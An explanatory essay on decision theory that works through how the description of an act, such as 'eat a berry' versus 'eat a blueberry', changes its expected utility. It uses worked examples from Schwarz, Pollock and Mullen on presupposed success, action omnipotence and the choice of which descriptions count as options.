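# How the description of actions affects decisions: options in decision theory and AI planning

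## Acts, descriptions and options

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose. Its standard version describes an agent with two sets of numbers, credences and utilities. Credences are the agent's subjective probabilities, such as how likely she thinks it is to rain. Utilities measure how good or bad she finds each possible outcome. On this account, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Economists use the theory to explain the demand for insurance, many philosophers treat it as an account of practical rationality, and AI researchers use it to design artificial agents.

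The theory also needs a list of options to compare, which textbook problems usually supply. *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014), for example, starts with a person who can either take the bus or walk to an appointment. Real agents have no such list, and there are many ways to describe each thing they can do.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) describes a walker who comes across a blueberry shrub one Sunday afternoon and eats a berry from it. She has eaten a berry, eaten a blueberry, and eaten a berry on a Sunday. All three descriptions are true of what she did, but she may not know that, for example if she has lost track of the days or cannot tell a blueberry from a poisonous tutsan berry.

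One description of an act is more specific than another if it entails the other and the other does not entail it. "Eating a blueberry" is more specific than "eating a berry", because anyone who eats a blueberry eats a berry, but a person can eat a berry that is not a blueberry. Neither "eating a blueberry" nor "eating a berry on a Sunday" is more specific than the other, since a person can do either without the other. "Eating a blueberry on a Sunday" is more specific than both. The relation is purely logical, so it does not depend on what the agent knows or cares about.

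### One act or several

Philosophers of action have argued since the 1950s about whether a person who can be described as doing several things at once performs one action or several. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* also discusses, comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man moves his arm up and down on a pump handle, which operates the pump, fills a house's water supply and, because the water contains poison, poisons the people inside. Anscombe held that these are four descriptions of a single action. The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed, writing that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature". When a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unwittingly alerts a burglar, Davidson counted one action, a movement of the body.

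This one-act view is appealing partly because it handles intention neatly. Suppose the man at the pump scares a nearby squirrel with his vigorous movements. He pumps intentionally but does not scare the squirrel intentionally. Anscombe could say both of one action because she held that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. She complained that counting a separate action for each description would be like taking the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* for two different men.

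Alvin Goldman, in *Action and Crime* (1994), defends the opposite view, that each description picks out a separate act. His main argument uses the principle that if "two" things are one, they must share all their properties. Suppose Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing woke Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep woke Molly, since Dolly's falling asleep had no effect on Molly. If the playing has a property that the putting-to-sleep lacks, they are two acts.

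A second argument uses the word "by". Jasper, playing chess, moves his hand, thereby moves his queen, thereby checkmates his opponent and thereby gives the opponent a heart attack. He gives his opponent a heart attack by checkmating him, but he does not move his queen by checkmating him. Checkmating is therefore related to giving the heart attack in a way that it is not related to moving the queen, and Goldman infers that checkmating and moving the queen are distinct. He builds his own account on this relation. An agent does one act by doing another, and the acts form a tree with a basic bodily movement at the root. In Ned's tree, the movement of his hands leads to the piano playing, which leads to two branches, one for Dolly and one for Molly, and he does neither by doing the other.

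The "by" relation is different from specificity, though the two are easily confused. Checkmating is not a more specific way of moving a queen, since a player can checkmate with a rook. But Goldman also separates acts that differ only in detail. John, tense after a quarrel with his wife, answers the telephone and says "hello" very loudly. His tension helps explain why he says it loudly but not why he says it at all, since he would have said "hello" anyway. For Goldman, this difference in explanation is enough to make saying "hello" and saying "hello" very loudly two acts.

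The many-acts view has an obvious problem. If pumping, pumping at noon and pumping with a smile are three acts, the man at the pump seems to have pumped three times. Goldman, discussing the parallel case of a man who kisses a woman tenderly on the cheek, replies that only one of the acts is an instance of exactly the type *kissing*; another is an instance of *kissing tenderly*, and so on. This gives the right number of kisses but still implies a great many acts. The one-act view has a different problem. If moving his hands caused the poisoning, and the poisoning is the moving of his hands, then moving his hands caused itself. Its defenders can answer that the truth of a "causes" sentence depends on how it describes the things it relates, or that this sentence is odd but true, like the sentence "a man married his widow". Neither answer is generally accepted. The philosopher Carl Ginet, who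 holds one of the intermediate positions, thought the whole dispute merely verbal.

Decision theory has a problem whichever side is right. If Anscombe and Davidson are right, the walker performs a single act, but two true descriptions of it can have different expected utilities. This is because expected utility depends on credences, and credences vary with the description. The walker is sure that she would be eating a berry but unsure that she would be eating a blueberry. We would expect one act to have one value, so someone has to decide which description to use.

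Now suppose Goldman is right that eating a blueberry on a Sunday and eating a berry are different acts. Each can then have its own value without paradox, but someone has to decide which acts on Goldman's tree to list as options. A walker who does the first also does the second, so she never has to choose between them, and it would be a mistake to list them as alternatives.

Schwarz speaks of one act as having many descriptions, without claiming to settle the dispute, and this usage is convenient. Here, an act is a particular thing that an agent does at a particular time, however anyone describes it. An act description is a phrase or proposition true of one or more acts, and an option is an act description included in a decision problem as one of the things to compare. The same problem arises if we count acts Goldman's way, though we would word it differently.

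Some evidence suggests that ordinary judgement could not supply the right count of acts. Ulatowski (2008), in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, gave 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes one of two stories modelled on Anscombe's. In both, Smith's job is to pump water to a house. In the first, he hears that someone has found a way to put a deadly poison in the source; in the second, the occupants are gravely ill and the additive is an antibiotic. Both times Smith says that he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay. The occupants then die or recover. Ulatowski asked whether Smith's operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning (or saving) the inhabitants. In the poison story, 61% of the students said it was the same thing. In the antibiotic story, 87% said the two were distinct.

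The difference is large and statistically significant (p < .001), but it comes from one pair of stories at one university, and the wording may explain part of it. "Saving" people sounds like something Smith deserves credit for, and a student who wanted to deny him that credit could do so only by answering "distinct". Ulatowski again reports in a later journal article, *Act Individuation*, that people distinguish actions differently depending on the moral character of the outcome. If that is right, intuition is a poor guide to setting up a decision problem, because we would need to know how good or bad the outcome was before we could count the options, and we list options to work out how good or bad each is likely to be.

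### Tables, functions and propositions

Decision theorists usually set out a problem as a table. Each row is an option. Each column is a state of the world, a condition outside the agent's control that makes a difference to what happens. Each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state, or the utility of the outcome. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean:

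| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Live on a boat | 200 (no storm damage) | 20 (storm damage) |
| Stay in home town | 100 (life as usual) | 100 (life as usual) |

Thoma then calls this table hopelessly underspecified. The would-be sailor also cares whether her money will last the year, so "life on a boat, no storm damage" combines outcomes she would value quite differently. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that an outcome needs more detail whenever the agent would strictly prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Applying this test fully produces enormous tables. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book gave the theory much of its modern form, called a problem that includes everything relevant a "grand world" problem. Real people solve smaller problems, and Joyce thinks they do so rationally as long as they have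 good reason to think the grand-world problem would have the same solution.

Savage also defined an option precisely, as a function that assigns one outcome to each state. Living on the boat is the function that assigns an undamaged boat to the state in the first column and a damaged one to the state in the second. The wording of the row label does not matter, because two phrases stand for the same option if they describe acts with the same outcome in every state. The walker's option can be a function that assigns a pleasant snack to states in which the shrub is a blueberry and poisoning to states in which it is a tutsan.

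As Bradley explains, Savage's approach requires that the agent's action have no causal influence on which state obtains, and that the desirability of an outcome not depend on the state in which it comes about. Some functions also correspond to nothing an agent can do. For example, one function assigns an undamaged boat to both columns, whether or not the boat is seaworthy, but nobody can carry it out, so a list of all the functions would include more than the things an agent can choose.

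Richard Jeffrey's rival theory, published in 1965, drops the division between acts, states and outcomes. It treats all three as propositions, which can be true or false and to which an agent can assign credences. The walker's option might be the proposition that she eats a berry from the shrub, and choosing an option means making the proposition true. (Jeffrey later gave a second account, in which options are more like gambles.) Schwarz prefers this framework because it allows logical and probabilistic connections between what an agent does and the state of the world, which Savage's table keeps separate. Descriptions also matter again in this framework, because a proposition has a definite content. "The walker eats a berry" and "the walker eats a blueberry" are different propositions, and an agent can have very different credences in them.

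### Two formulas for expected utility

In Jeffrey's framework there are two main ways to calculate an option's expected utility. Write *X* for the option, *O* for a possible outcome, *U* for utility and *Cr* for credence. The evidential formula is

$$EU(X) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,Cr(O \mid X).$$

Here *Cr(O | X)* is the agent's credence in the outcome *O* conditional on the option *X*, which is the share of her credence in *X* that goes to cases where *O* is also true. She multiplies the utility of each outcome by its conditional credence and adds the results.

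The causal formula looks almost the same:

$$EU(X) = \sum_{O} U(O)\,Cr(O \backslash X).$$

The backslash stands for a different kind of supposition. The agent asks how likely the outcome would be if she were to take the option, without treating her choice as evidence about things it could not affect.

Often this makes no difference. Suppose the sailor thinks it an even chance that her boat is seaworthy, and that her choice has no bearing on the matter, either as a cause or as a clue. Both formulas then give living on the boat an expected utility of

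$$0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 20 = 110,$$

against 100 for staying at home, so she should go.

Suppose the sailor in Thoma's example knows that she tends to go to sea in exactly those years when she has been careless about everything, including maintenance. Her going is then evidence that the boat is in poor shape. If her credence that the boat is seaworthy, conditional on her going, is 0.3, the evidential value of going falls to 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = 74, and by that formula she should stay at home. The causal formula still uses a probability of 0.5, because her decision does not affect the boat's condition, so the value remains 110. Philosophers have argued for half a century about which formula is right in such cases, which they call Newcomb problems.

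That argument is largely separate from the problem of descriptions. Both formulas contain *X*, and neither restricts what can be substituted for it. In the original story, replacing "live on a boat" with "live on a seaworthy boat" changes the 110 to 200, even though the sailor and the hull are the same. A description can also include too little. "Eat something" does not settle whether the walker takes a berry from the shrub or a cracker from her bag, so its expected utility mixes the prospects of two quite different acts.

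Schwarz notes that a theorist who studies decision problems in the abstract can take the list of options as given, but one who wants to explain what people do, or to advise them, has to say where the list comes from. He suggests that an option should contain no information about the world of which the agent is unsure, but should be detailed enough to distinguish the act from everything else she could do. These two demands often conflict, which makes it hard to say which propositions should count as options.

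## Descriptions that presuppose success

The walker at the shrub has to decide whether to eat. Schwarz attaches no numbers to her choice, so suppose that eating a blueberry would be worth 10 to her, eating a tutsan berry -100, and walking on 0. She thinks the two kinds of shrub equally likely. "Eat a berry" then has an expected utility of

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -45,$$

and she should walk on.

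Now add "eat a blueberry" to her list. Conditional on her eating a blueberry, her credence that she is eating a tutsan berry is zero, so the evidential formula gives

$$1 \times 10 + 0 \times (-100) = 10.$$

The list now has "eat a blueberry" at 10, "walk on" at 0 and "eat a berry" at -45. An agent who picks the option with the highest number reaches for the shrub, making the same movement that scored -45 when described as "eat a berry". Schwarz points out that this can happen even if she is fairly sure the berry is poisonous. If her credence that the shrub is a blueberry falls to 0.01, "eat a berry" drops to -98.9, but "eat a blueberry" stays at 10.

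The arithmetic is correct, and the figure of 10 measures how welcome it would be to learn that she was eating a blueberry. But she can only choose whether to eat the berry in front of her, not whether it is a blueberry or a tutsan berry. That the berry is a blueberry is a *presupposed fact*, meaning that the description entails it, she is unsure of it, and she cannot settle it by choosing.

A table in Savage's style makes the problem visible:

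| | Shrub is a blueberry (0.5) | Shrub is a tutsan (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a berry | 10 | -100 |
| Eat a blueberry | 10 | (no entry) |
| Walk on | 0 | 0 |

The second row has a gap, because nobody can eat a blueberry from a tutsan shrub. The calculation that gave 10 in effect averaged over the only column with an entry. Savage requires an option to have an outcome in every state, which rules out this row. But this requirement protects the walker only if the table has the right columns. If she had never heard of tutsans, her table would have only one column, and eating would get a value of 10 again.

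If the shrub is in fact a blueberry, she can eat a blueberry simply by eating, so we can't take "eat a blueberry" off the list on the grounds that she can't do it. Schwarz makes the same point in *What are our options? (again)* with Bob, who correctly suspects that a button is a light switch. Bob can press the button, so he can turn on the light by pressing it. In general, someone who can make a proposition *P* true can also make "*P* and *Q*" true, where *Q* is any fact outside her control. Schwarz allows for odd exceptions, such as a person who tries to make both true, wastes her effort on *Q* and never acts on *P*. But usually every fact about the world, known or unknown, yields another description of something the agent can do.

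### The size of the error

Let *a* be a description without the presupposed fact, such as "eat a berry", and let *Q* be the fact that the other description adds. Write *p* for the agent's credence in *Q* given *a*. Write *G* for the value of doing *a* when *Q* is true and *B* for its value when *Q* is false. (Both can be averages over many finer possibilities.) The value of *a* is

$$EU(a) = pG + (1-p)B.$$

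Once *Q* is part of the description, the cases where it is false drop out, so

$$EU(a \text{ and } Q) = G.$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the overstatement:

$$G - pG - (1-p)B = (1-p)(G-B).$$

The error is the chance that the presupposed fact is false, multiplied by how much worse the outcome would then be. For the walker this is 0.5 × 110 = 55, the difference between -45 and 10. The error is largest for acts that are likely to go wrong and have much worse outcomes when they do.

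Eating is better than walking on only if

$$10p - 100(1-p) > 0,$$

which means that *p* must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. At any lower credence "eat a blueberry" leads her to the wrong choice:

| Credence that it is a blueberry | "Eat a berry" | "Eat a blueberry" | Overstatement | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 10 | 1.1 | eat |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 10 | 5.5 | eat |
| 0.80 | -12 | 10 | 22 | walk on |
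| 0.50 | -45 | 10 | 55 | walk on |
| 0.10 | -89 | 10 | 99 | walk on |

In the top two rows, the value is wrong but the choice is still right. An overstatement leads to the wrong choice only when the value of the best alternative lies between the act's true value and its overstated value.

An extra detail causes no error if the agent does not care about it. If the walker has lost track of the days, "eat a berry on a Sunday" presupposes something she is unsure of. But the day does not matter to her, so *G* equals *B* and the formula gives an error of zero. The error can also be negative. Schwarz mentions a person who buys a lottery ticket that happens to be a losing one. "Buy a losing ticket" truly describes what she does, but its value leaves out the chance of winning. Similarly, "eat a tutsan berry" scores -100, which understates the value of eating by 55.

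The risk that a presupposition is false also grows with the number of presupposed facts. Suppose a description presupposes ten facts, each 95% likely and independent of the others. The chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. With the walker's values for success and failure, the act would still score 10 under that description, but its expected value would be about -34. A person checking the ten facts one by one might miss this risk, because each fact is likely to be true.

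### Why the causal formula does not help

Schwarz shows that the causal formula also gives the wrong answer, even though it does not treat the walker's choice as evidence about the species of the shrub. The formula uses the probability that she would be poisoned if she were to eat a blueberry. In any situation where she eats a blueberry, she is not eating a tutsan berry, so this probability is again zero and the expected utility is again 10.

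The two formulas differ in how they assign probabilities to facts that the option leaves open. But the option "eat a blueberry" specifies the berry's species, so the species is part of what the agent supposes, and both formulas assign probability 1 to whatever she supposes.

For the careless sailor, going to sea was worth 110 on the causal formula and 74 on the evidential one, but "live on a seaworthy boat" is worth 200 on both. The second description therefore overstates the value of going to sea by 90 on the causal formula and 126 on the evidential one. The sailor makes this error with either formula, but its size differs because the choice of formula changes *p*.

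### "Eat a berry" presupposes something too

The same problem affects descriptions that seem unproblematic. Schwarz is fairly but not entirely sure that he could raise his arms, because his muscles might have just stopped working or he might be a brain in a vat. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.001 to being paralysed, which would have a value of -1000. If she is not paralysed, raising her arms and not raising them are both worth 0 to her.

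"Raise my arms" entails that her arms work, so its value is 0. "Leave my arms down" is compatible with paralysis, so its value is about 0.001 × (-1000) = -1. On these figures, she should raise her arms, as if doing so would protect her from paralysis. Schwarz thinks it obvious that wanting not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms. The overstatement formula gives an error of 0.001 × 1000 = 1, which is the entire apparent advantage of raising them.

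"Eat a berry" has the same defect, since a paralysed walker would not eat anything. Schwarz nonetheless thinks this description is usually adequate. The value of eating depends little on how she picks the berry, and adding a column for sudden paralysis to her table would almost certainly not change the recommendation. He treats ordinary act descriptions as simplifications, which are safe when the possibilities they leave out are too unlikely or unimportant to affect the choice. When failure is a realistic possibility, he suggests describing the decision rather than the act, as in "decide to eat a berry".

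The arms example shows that a description can be unsafe even when the probability it ignores is small. A thousand-to-one chance decided the choice there because the agent was otherwise indifferent, and whenever an agent is otherwise indifferent between two options, even a tiny overstatement will decide the choice.

### Pollock and the bus strike

The philosopher John Pollock takes a different approach to the same problem in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (2002). He considers a man choosing between going to a movie and staying at home with a book. The man would enjoy the movie more, but he can get there only by bus, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike.

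Suppose the movie is worth 10 and the book 6. If he sets out and finds no buses, he comes home late and reads for half an hour, which is worth 1. The expected utility of "go to the movie" is 10, because it averages over the outcomes that follow if he actually goes, and if he actually goes then the buses were running. The chance of a strike makes no difference to this number. But setting out is worth only

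$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5,$$

so he should stay at home. This is the overstatement formula again, with "the buses are running" as the presupposed fact: 0.5 × (10 - 1) = 4.5.

In the berry case, the walker does eat something, but the description is wrong about what she eats. In the movie case, the description is wrong about whether the man performs the action at all. This second mistake rests on an assumption Pollock calls *action omnipotence*, which is that an agent can infallibly perform any of the actions she is choosing between. An action *A* is infallibly performable if the probability that the agent does *A* if she tries and the probability that she can try are both 1.

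Pollock thinks that no ordinary action passes this test, and the founders of decision theory did not restrict themselves to actions that do. Jeffrey discussed whether to take red or white wine to a dinner party, and Savage whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl that already held five good ones. A guest can drop the bottle on the way, and even moving a finger can fail. In another of Pollock's examples, someone will pay you $10 if you wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes' time, or $100 if you wiggle your right one. Your right finger is paralysed now, and you do not know whether it will have recovered by then. If we compare the two wiggles, the right finger is the better choice however unlikely a recovery is, because wiggling it earns $100 rather than $10. But if we compare the two attempts, the right finger is better only if the chance of recovery is above 10%.

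Decision analysts, who help organisations with practical choices, have a standard way of handling such cases, which is to move the uncertainty from the action to its consequences, so that the choice is between *trying* to go to the movie and staying at home. Pollock once held that decision theory should apply only to tryings, but he gave this up because people cannot always try. For example, nobody can try to paint a block that she believes has burned to ash. He also rejected the proposal that the options are decisions. He concluded that no set of infallible actions exists, so he kept ordinary actions as options and changed how he scored them.

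### Discounting for failure

An obvious way to change the score is to multiply the value of the action by the chance of success:

$$EV(A) \times P(A \mid \text{try } A).$$

Here *EV* is expected value, calculated in the usual way. Pollock reserves the name "expected utility" for the measure he eventually arrives at.

Multiplying by the chance of success fails because the agent pays the costs of trying whether or not she succeeds. Pollock's example is a man trying to move a boulder with a pry bar, who may wear himself out and hurt his back without shifting it. To put numbers on it, suppose that moving the boulder is worth 100, the effort costs 30, and the chance of success is 0.25. Successfully moving the boulder is worth 70, and a quarter of that is 17.5, which looks like a reason to try. But the man gets the 100 only a quarter of the time and pays the 30 every time, so trying is worth

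$$0.25 \times 100 - 30 = -5.$$

Multiplying by the chance of success charged him for only a quarter of his effort.

The remedy is to use the expected value of trying, *EV(try A)*, which includes the costs of failed attempts. This is enough for the boulder and for the bus strike, since the man can at least set out for the bus stop. It is not enough when the agent may be unable to try. Pollock imagines a war game in which one side plans to attack with a particular aeroplane, and the enemy may destroy it on the ground first. The chance that this will happen should count against the plan, and it does not affect the expected value of trying to attack. So it seems that we should multiply again, this time by the chance of being able to try:

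$$EV(\text{try } A) \times P(\text{can try } A).$$

Pollock shows with an example that this is wrong too. Suppose you will receive $10 whatever you do. One act would add $10, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to try it. If you can try it, you are certain to succeed. The other act would add $1, and you are certain to be able to do it.

Suppose you have $10. A riskier act would leave you with $20, but there is only a 50% chance that you will be able to do it. A safe act is certain to leave you with $11. If you multiply each amount by the chance that you can do the act, the riskier act scores $10 and the safe act $11, which favors the safe act. This is clearly a mistake, because multiplying this way counts being unable to do the riskier act as leaving you with nothing, when you would still have your original $10. Choosing the riskier act therefore leaves you with $20 half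 the time and $10 the other half, for an average of $15.

So we should discount only what the act adds. Pollock calculates this by subtracting the value of doing nothing, meaning performing none of the acts under consideration. The riskier act has a 50% chance of adding $10, which is worth $5, and the safe act adds $1.

Pollock's measure needs one more correction because it can still make the blueberry error, which he designed it to avoid. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery whose prize is a single $20 bill. Now consider turning a $20 bill through 360 degrees in your hand. You can try this only if you have won, so the expected value of trying is $20. The expected value of doing nothing is a tiny fraction of a cent. The difference is almost $20, but turning the bill is pointless. The $20 comes from winning the lottery, which the description "turn the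 bill round" presupposes.

Pollock's solution is to make the comparison fair by presupposing the same thing on both sides. He compares trying the act with doing nothing *in the cases where you could have tried it*. If you have the bill and leave it alone, you also have $20, so turning it round adds nothing. The complete measure is

$$P(\text{can try } A) \times \big[EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{do nothing, given that one can try } A)\big].$$

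If the agent is certain that she cannot try, Pollock sets the measure at 0. For the sure $10 it gives

$$0.5 \times (20 - 10) = 5$$

for the riskier act and

$$1 \times (11 - 10) = 1$$

for the safe one.

### Choosing an act as adopting a policy

Pollock admits that this looks ad hoc, since he arrived at it by patching one counterexample after another. His justification is that it ranks acts in the same order as something much more natural, a *conditional policy*: try *A* if you can, and otherwise do nothing. To see why, write *C* for "the agent can try *A*". The policy leads to an attempt if *C* is true and to nothing if it is false, so its value is

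$$P(C)\,EV(\text{try } A) + P(\text{not } C)\,EV(\text{nothing} \mid \text{not } C).$$

Doing nothing in every case has the value

$$P(C)\,EV(\text{nothing} \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,EV(\text{nothing} \mid \text{not } C).$$

Subtract the second from the first. The terms for the cases where she cannot try are identical and cancel, leaving

$$P(C)\big[EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{nothing} \mid C)\big],$$

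which is Pollock's measure. It is the amount that the policy adds to doing nothing. Since the value of doing nothing is the same whichever act we are considering, the act with the highest score is also the one with the best policy. In the example of the sure $10, the policies are worth $15 and $11, and the scores of 5 and 1 are what remains after subtracting 10.

It makes sense to think of a choice as adopting a policy because there is always some delay between deciding and acting. Whether the delay lasts years or a fraction of a second, the buses can stop running or the aeroplane can burn before the agent acts. So, strictly speaking, she can now settle only that she will try if she gets the chance.

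In his later work Pollock adopted causal decision theory, which required a change to the measure. Pollock (2003) returns to the war game in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*. If the aeroplane is still there when it is needed, this is a sign that earlier attacks have crippled the enemy's air force, in which case the new attack is more likely to succeed.

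Suppose the probability that the enemy is already crippled is 0.4. A crippled enemy cannot destroy the aeroplane, and an intact one has a 50% chance of doing so. The aeroplane therefore survives with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. An attack succeeds 90% of the time against a crippled enemy and 20% of the time against an intact one. Under the causal formula, the attack is not evidence about the enemy's state, so the chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. But the attack can take place only if the aeroplane has survived. Given that it has, the probability that the enemy is crippled rises to 4/7, and the chance of success to 0.6.

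Pollock therefore replaces *EV(try A)* with the expected value of trying *given that one can try*. This makes no difference under the evidential formula, because anyone who tries must have been able to try, but it can change the choice under the causal formula, as the move from 0.48 to 0.6 suggests.

### What the agent has to know

To score a single act with Pollock's measure, an agent needs the probability that she will be able to try, the value of trying (including the bad effects of failed attempts), and the value of doing nothing when she could have tried. She also needs to know roughly how she would fail. For the man with the pry bar, it matters a good deal whether a failed attempt leaves him tired or with a bad back.

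Pollock's *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* mostly leaves open what kind of probability this is. His 2006 book *Thinking about Acting* argues that subjective probabilities make no sense for realistic agents, and that decisions should rest on objective ones. If he is right, the man at home needs justified beliefs about how likely strikes are in circumstances like these, and feeling that a strike is about as likely as not isn't enough.

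The philosopher Adam Morton doubts that a limited agent can manage all this. In his review of *Thinking about Acting*, he points out that Pollock set out to describe how agents with limited memory and computing power should decide, but ended up asking them to do more complicated calculations than an idealised agent would need. "It is hard enough being very finite; being knowingly finite seems harder yet", he writes. Morton concedes that Pollock argues at each stage that the work is manageable, but adds that people also make slips, and that a procedure that needs few resources in theory can still be hard to follow correctly.

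Pollock's policy ends with "otherwise do nothing", but people who cannot carry out their first choice normally turn to their second. Suppose one act adds 10 but you have only a 50% chance of being able to try it, while another reliably adds 6. Pollock's measure gives 5 and 6, so by that measure you should choose the second. But if the second act will still be available later, planning on the first and falling back on the second is better, because that plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Pollock mentions policies of this form in a footnote but does not use them in his measure. An agent who uses them has to know which alternatives will still be open after a failure.

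Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, finds a different fault in the same term. Jane, out hiking, comes to a raging creek and can either ford it or go home. She suspects that a man called Black may strike her down just as she is about to decide. She gives a probability of 0.5 to being able to decide to ford the creek and 0.8 to being able to decide to go home. If Black strikes her down as she is about to decide to go home, she does nothing, and she is also unable to try to ford the creek. That outcome therefore counts towards the "otherwise do nothing" part of the policy for fording. Mullen rightly objects that the value of fording then depends partly on how bad it would be for Black to strike her as she chose to go home.

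Jane's case also breaks the link between Pollock's measure and his policies, at least on the evidential formula. The link relied on terms that cancelled because doing nothing was no evidence about whether the agent could have tried. For Jane, doing nothing is strong evidence that Black has struck. The objection matters when the same event both stops the agent from trying and harms her. Such cases are rare, since people who cannot try something usually lose only the opportunity.

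Pollock says that trying to do something normally means trying to carry out a plan for doing it, and that what a person can try depends on what she believes. On this account, the walker can try to eat a blueberry. She takes a berry from the shrub and eats it, which is worth -45. Pollock's measure correctly gives 1 × (-45 - 0) = -45.

But someone could read the description to mean that the walker can try to eat a blueberry from this shrub only if there are blueberries on it. Her probability of being able to try is then 0.5. Trying is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the measure gives 0.5 × (10 - 0) = 5, and eating again ranks above walking on. The 5 is the correct value of the policy "eat if these are blueberries, and otherwise do nothing". A botanist could follow that policy, but the walker cannot, because she can't tell whether these are blueberries.

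## Why keeping only the most specific options can backfire

Pollock kept ordinary actions on the list of options and changed how he scored them. The other approach is to keep the usual scores and restrict what goes on the list. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz states three conditions for being on the list, one of which keeps only the most specific descriptions. That condition solves a problem, but it can remove the only entry that would have let the agent recognize a danger.

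### Ability, Cover and Maximality

Under the *Ability* condition, a proposition is an option only if some decision available to the agent would make it true. Suppose a hiker at a junction can turn left or right, and someone adds "lift off into the sky" to her list of options. If she would love to fly, this entry may well have the highest expected utility. She would then count as irrational for staying on the ground, which seems unfair.

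Some condition like this is unavoidable. The philosopher Hedden (2012) points out in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that the expected utility formula assigns a number to any proposition, including the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Most people would give this a far higher number than anything they could do this afternoon, but it makes no sense to tell them to bring it about. Hedden wants a theory of what people ought to do to guide them, support praise and criticism, and predict what rational people will do, and he argues that it can't do any of this unless "ought" implies "can".

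*Cover*, by contrast, requires that for any proposition the agent can make true, there is an option that would result in that proposition being true if she chose it. A table with a row for turning left but no row for turning right fails this test. One row can cover several propositions. If the left-hand path leads past a waterfall, "turn left" also covers "walk past a waterfall", even if the hiker has never heard of the waterfall.

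*Maximality* is the condition that a description is an option only if no other option entails it. If "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand" are options, "raise a hand" is not, because each of them entails it.

Schwarz finds these conditions intuitively appealing and thinks that together they give a neat picture, though he does not claim to prove them. In this picture, each decision available to the agent has a complete account of everything that would be true if she made it. An option is a less detailed version of one of these accounts, and no two options can be true together. It is hard to say how much detail to leave out.

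### What the maximality rule gets right

Mullen illustrates the usual argument for such a rule with Jill, who goes into a clothes shop wanting only a red jumper. Suppose a red jumper is worth 10 to her and a black or grey one is worth 0, and she thinks that if she bought a jumper, it would be equally likely to be any of the three colours. "Buy a red jumper" then scores 10 and "buy a jumper" about 3.3. If both are options, it seems that Jill ought to buy a red jumper and ought not to buy a jumper, which is impossible.

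Mullen doubts that this is a good reason for the rule. A defender of the longer list could reply that the low score for "buy a jumper" means only that Jill should not leave the colour to chance. In any case, the extra entry does her no harm, since the red jumper still has the highest score.

In other cases the extra entry ranks highest. Schwarz imagines that someone will reward you for closing your eyes unintentionally and punish you for closing them intentionally. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. You now think that if your eyes do close, the cause will probably be something like a sneeze.

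Suppose the reward is worth 10, the punishment -10 and keeping your eyes open 0, and your credence that a closing would be unintentional is 0.9. Then "close your eyes" has an expected utility of

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 8.$$

This beats keeping them open. But if you act on this advice you will be closing your eyes intentionally, and you will get -10.

| Description | Expected utility | Can you decide to do it? |
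|---|---|---|
| Close your eyes unintentionally | 10 | no |
| Close your eyes | 8 | only by closing them intentionally |
| Keep your eyes open | 0 | yes |
| Close your eyes intentionally | -10 | yes |

The ability requirement removes the top row. The maximality requirement removes "close your eyes", because "close your eyes intentionally" entails it. The remaining options are worth 0 and -10, so you correctly keep your eyes open.

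The rule works here only because the list includes "close your eyes intentionally". A list with just "close your eyes" and "keep your eyes open" satisfies all three conditions, yet the rule still recommends closing them. The causal formula does not help, because a sneeze may also be the most likely way your eyes *would* close.

Mullen has a similar case about a driver called Nim, who is stuck in a congested lane. It would be best for him to stay in his lane and not accelerate, because changing lanes is illegal and accelerating in his own lane would send him into a truck. But he expects to change lanes, and in that case he had better accelerate to avoid holding up the traffic. To put numbers on this, suppose his credence that he will change lanes is 0.99, whatever he does with the pedal, and his utilities are as follows:

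| | Change lanes | Stay in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 5 | -100 |
| Don't accelerate | 0 | 10 |

"Accelerate" then scores 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (-100) = 3.95, and "don't accelerate" scores 0.1. If these are Nim's only two options, he should accelerate. If the options are the four combinations, the maximality rule removes plain "accelerate", and he should stay in his lane and not accelerate, which is worth 10.

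In both cases, the score of the broadly described option depends on the agent's prediction of how she would carry it out. That prediction is a poor basis for a decision when she could decide how to carry it out. The best reason to prefer more specific descriptions is that they remove this prediction from the calculation.

### How the rule hides a risk

The same preference for detail is dangerous for the walker at the shrub. "Eat a blueberry" entails "eat a berry", so if both are on her list, the maximality rule deletes "eat a berry", which scores -45, and keeps "eat a blueberry", which scores 10.

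The deletion does not change the winner, since "eat a blueberry" already had the highest score. But before it, someone checking the list could notice that the same movement of the hand had two very different scores, and ask why. After the deletion, the list contains only "eat a blueberry" at 10 and "walk on" at 0, with no sign that the berry might be poisonous.

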